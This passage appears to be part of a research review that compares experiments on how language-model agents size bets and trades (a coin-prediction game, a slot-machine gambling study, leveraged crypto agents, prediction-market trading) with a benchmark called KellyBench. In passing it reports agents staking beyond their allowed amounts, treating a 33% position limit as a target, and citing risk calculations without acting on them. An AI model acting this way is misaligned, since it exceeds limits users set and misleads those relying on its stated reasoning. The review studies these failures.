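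The experiment can't show how any of these models would handle the risk of ruin. Each match came with a new $100 limit, so a loss never reduced what a model could stake next. A model would maximise its expected profit by staking the full $100 on every bet with a positive edge and nothing on the rest, so Gemini's average stake of $84 is not reckless in itself. If the bankroll carried over between bets, staking 84% of it each time would leave less than 3% after two losses in a row.

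### When larger stakes were more accurate

In a different kind of experiment, stakes were a good guide to accuracy. Todasco and Silberrad (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. Each predictor started with a million fictional coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction at even odds. Across nine runs, the larger bets were right more often:

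| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The models could evidently tell which of their predictions were safest, and they bet more money on them. This is evidence that language models have some ability to match the size of a bet to its chance of winning.

But Todasco and Silberrad's game is much easier than KellyBench because it uses even odds. At even odds, any prediction with more than a 50% chance of being right is a good bet, and the higher the chance, the better the bet. Bookmakers offer lower odds on likelier results, so backing a strong favourite, such as Manchester City at Burnley, can still lose money on average. A bettor who staked more on the likeliest winners would do well in the game but could lose steadily in KellyBench.

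The coin game doesn't test the overall size of the stakes either. Even the smallest bets were right about three times in four, no single bet could exceed 100,000 coins, and no run lost money in any round. The average bankroll grew to 6.7 million. In three runs, a model broke a rule by staking about 0.2% more than it had. Todasco and Silberrad conclude that software outside the model should check this arithmetic.

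### Slot machines and the freedom to choose a stake

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models could go broke much more easily. Six older and mostly small models played a simulated slot machine with $100. It paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% of the stake on average. The Kelly stake was therefore zero, and a model could stop at any time.

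Each model played 3,200 games under 32 different prompts. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and the model chose the amount in the other half.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets | Average rounds, chosen bets | Average chosen bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | $24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $18 |
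| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | $20 |

The models went broke in different ways. Gemini typically made a few large bets, while Llama made many moderate ones.

The percentages in the first column are low partly because of the rules. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and the average game with fixed bets lasted between two and nine rounds. A model that could bet $100 at once could lose it all in one round.

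Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both kinds of game had the same maximum bet of $10, $30, $50 or $70. The model had to stake the maximum every round with fixed betting, but could stake any amount up to the maximum with free betting. Across three models, bankruptcy was still more common with free betting at every limit, by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though free betting only allowed the models to bet less. GPT-4o mini, for example, bet an average of $15 to $20 when the limit was $70, but it kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds. When a game is unfavourable, many moderate bets can lose more money than one large bet followed by stopping.

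A further experiment on Llama added one freedom at a time:

| Rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Fixed $70 stake | 2% |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model picks a new stake every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks a new stake every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Almost all of the increase came from letting the model choose a new stake after seeing a result. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of loss chasing, in which a gambler bets more to win back a loss. But choosing again may also have raised bankruptcy by letting the model play longer. With a fixed stake of $70, a loss left the model with $30, too little for another bet of the same size, and it usually stopped there. When it could choose a new stake, it could bet less and continue.

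Their measure of chasing has a similar problem. When models chose their bets, the share of the balance at stake rose by an average of 58% after a loss. But the measure counts every decrease as zero, so a bettor who randomly stakes 10% or 20% of the balance each round would show an average rise of 25% without chasing losses. The comparison with wins is more useful. The average rise after a win was 28%, about half as large. Some of that difference is automatic, because a bet of the same size is a larger share of the balance after a loss than after a win.

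Agents in KellyBench usually decided how to size their bets in advance. They wrote a staking rule into a script and ran it on each matchday, so a loss changed the rule only if the agent edited it. The best-documented edits made the bets smaller. Opus 4.6 cut its Kelly fraction in one run, and GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets in another. The closest match to the slot-machine results is the run in which Kimi K2.5 calculated a Kelly stake but bet everything instead. Lee and colleagues' results are a good reason to worry about agents that choose each stake afresh, as Kimi often did, but they don't explain losses from a script that applies the same bad rule all season.

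A second game in the same study tested the effect of goals. Telling models to set their own target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and in almost half of those games the model raised its target during play. Telling models to maximise their reward made no difference in that game. KellyBench's instruction to grow the bankroll is closer to that prompt.

### Leverage that ignored volatility

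In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined six months of records from two groups of trading agents that their own company ran. The evidence on sizing comes mainly from the second group, several hundred agents that users set up to trade cryptocurrencies and other assets with borrowed money. Most had pretend accounts of $10,000 but traded at live prices.

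These agents chose their leverage, the ratio of a position's size to the money put up for it. At 5× leverage, a 1% fall in the price costs 5% of that money, and a fall of about 20% wipes it out. The exchange liquidates (closes) the position before the price falls that far.

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving. The most volatile group had 5.7 times the volatility of the calmest, but the median leverage was 5× in all six. Agents took somewhat larger positions in more volatile assets. In the calmest group, 0.7% of positions ended in liquidation, compared with 4.3% in the most volatile.

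For small price movements, the Kelly leverage is roughly the expected return divided by the variance. If volatility is 5.7 times as high and the expected return is the same, the leverage should be about one thirty-second as large. If the expected return rises in proportion to volatility, the leverage should still be 5.7 times smaller. Neither group of agents showed any ability to predict prices, so the right leverage was probably zero.

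GPT-5.4 made a comparable mistake in KellyBench when it staked the same percentage at every price, but it was following a rule it had written itself. The trading agents' leverage mostly followed the user's risk setting, and when users asked in writing for a particular leverage, the agents came close to it. Barton and colleagues' record is therefore weak evidence about how a model would size positions on its own.

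The company told agents to calculate how far the price would have to move to trigger liquidation before they opened a position. They did so 45% of the time, but it didn't change the sizes they chose. Positions with the calculation were liquidated more often than those without it (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because the more aggressive agents were more likely to write it down. Similarly, in some KellyBench runs, agents discussed the Kelly criterion and then sized their bets by another method.

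### Limits and Kelly stakes in code

If a model ignores its own calculations, a limit in its instructions may not work either. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper from the same company, the instructions allowed agents to put "up to 33%" of their money into one asset. Some agents treated 33% as a target and kept trading to get back to it.

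Software can cap the size of a model's bets, whatever the model chooses. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where a contract pays $1 if an event happens. The system refused any purchase that would put more than 15% of an account into one market. Zhang and colleagues added this limit to stop models from betting everything at once. After 57 days, all six models had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money, but no account was close to zero.

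The results can't be attributed entirely to the limit, since nobody ran the same models without it. The limit also allows large losses. Seven maximum losses in a row would take 68% of an account, and related bets can fail together. Grok 4.20 lost 9% of its account in under six hours when several related positions lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro's thirteen bets on one KellyBench matchday carried the same kind of risk.

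Zhang and colleagues rank the accuracy of a model's first prediction as the main influence on its results, ahead of position sizing. Grady and colleagues likewise consider weak forecasts the main cause of the KellyBench losses. Zhang and colleagues' ranking is only rough, however, because it is based on six models. GLM-4.7 lost the least money despite winning 31% of its settled positions, while Grok 4.20 won 52% and lost more.

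A more direct test of sizing keeps the forecasts the same and changes only the trading rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, did this with old forecasts from an agent they had built for Polymarket, another prediction market. In their system a language model estimates the probability, and ordinary code then applies quarter Kelly and a set of limits that the model can't override. They compared five rules:

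| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stake proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on edges above five points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that passed the risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on trades that passed the risk checks | 42 | +15.9% |

The last two rows cover the same 42 trades, so the difference in their results comes entirely from the stakes. In the second row, staking more on larger claimed edges turned a modest loss into a very large one. The model was often most wrong where it disagreed most with the market, as Opus 4.6 was on Burnley.

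Quarter Kelly succeeded even though it also stakes more on larger edges. One reason is that the risk checks had removed 16 trades, which together lost about $42 on $160 in flat stakes. Another may be how the Kelly formula treats price. For a ten-point gap between the model's probability and the market's, full Kelly stakes 12.5% of the bankroll on a contract priced at 20 cents and 50% on one priced at 80 cents, whereas a stake proportional to the gap is the same for both. Kelly thus shifts money away from longshots, where false edges may have been more common. But 42 trades are too few to establish any of this, and Wang and colleagues call their results preliminary.

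One of their examples shows why quarter Kelly needs other limits. The market price implied a 34.6% chance that oil would stay below $100 a barrel until the end of the month, and the model estimated 82%. Full Kelly would stake 72.5% of the bankroll, and quarter Kelly 18.1%. If the market was right, the quarter Kelly stake would hurt long-run growth as much as giving away 2.8% of the bankroll, which is worse than Opus's bet on Burnley. Most of the system's bets were far smaller than this one would be, since its average stake in the replay was about $20 on a bankroll of roughly $1,000.

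### Newer agents that stake on their own models

The most recent of these experiments also has one of the tasks most similar to KellyBench's. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) gave agents market data with dates and names removed so that they couldn't rely on memory. The agents built forecasting models and staked a virtual $10 on them over four rounds, each covering about a year of data. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 20.2%, Kimi K3 gained 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.2%.

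Better forecasts explain most of the gap between Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol. Bet sizing explains about a third of the gap between Opus and Kimi K3, or roughly three percentage points. Forecasts and the rounds Kimi missed explain the rest. So bet sizing mattered, but less than in the worst KellyBench runs.

The payout rule is the likely reason. An agent's profit or loss is its stake multiplied by a score between −1 and +1, and typical scores are small. An agent that staked its whole balance in each of the four rounds would gain 21.6% if it scored 0.05 every time and lose 18.5% if it scored −0.05. Agents can hardly go broke under this rule and are more likely to stake too little. In a related test, Bencsik and colleagues found that 96% of forecasting models did badly in the practice period, but 98% then did well in all four later rounds. An agent that trusted its practice results would have held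 back money needlessly.

Their work confirms another KellyBench problem, the misleading backtest. Some agents tested their forecasts on randomly chosen days when the neighbouring days were in the training data. Of the 28 runs that did this, 26 overstated their accuracy by a wide margin. Agents that tested on a later period nearly always estimated their accuracy about right. In KellyBench, seven of the 25 runs leaked results into their backtests or predictions, and an agent that trusts such a backtest has a reason to stake too much.

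### Which KellyBench findings appear elsewhere

Several of the KellyBench failures also occurred outside football betting and in models other than the five it tested. These models bet on doubtful disagreements with the market, trusted flawed tests of their own forecasts, and wrote about risk without changing the size of their positions. Wang and colleagues' replay also supports the point that the same forecasts can lead to very different results depending on the stakes.

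There is much less evidence about ruin. Lee and colleagues' models often went broke, but they were older, chose their bets one at a time and had no chance of finding an edge. The newer models mostly bet under limits or payout rules that made ruin unlikely. None of these experiments shows how often a current model would lose everything if it wrote its own staking rule and ran it for a whole season with no bet limit.

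These experiments also can't show how often agents write correct Kelly code and never run it, as happened in seven KellyBench runs. In the World Cup, coin and slot-machine experiments, the models stated their stakes directly, and in Wang and colleagues' system the code always ran. Testing for this failure requires an agent that writes the rule itself and is responsible for running it hundreds of steps later.
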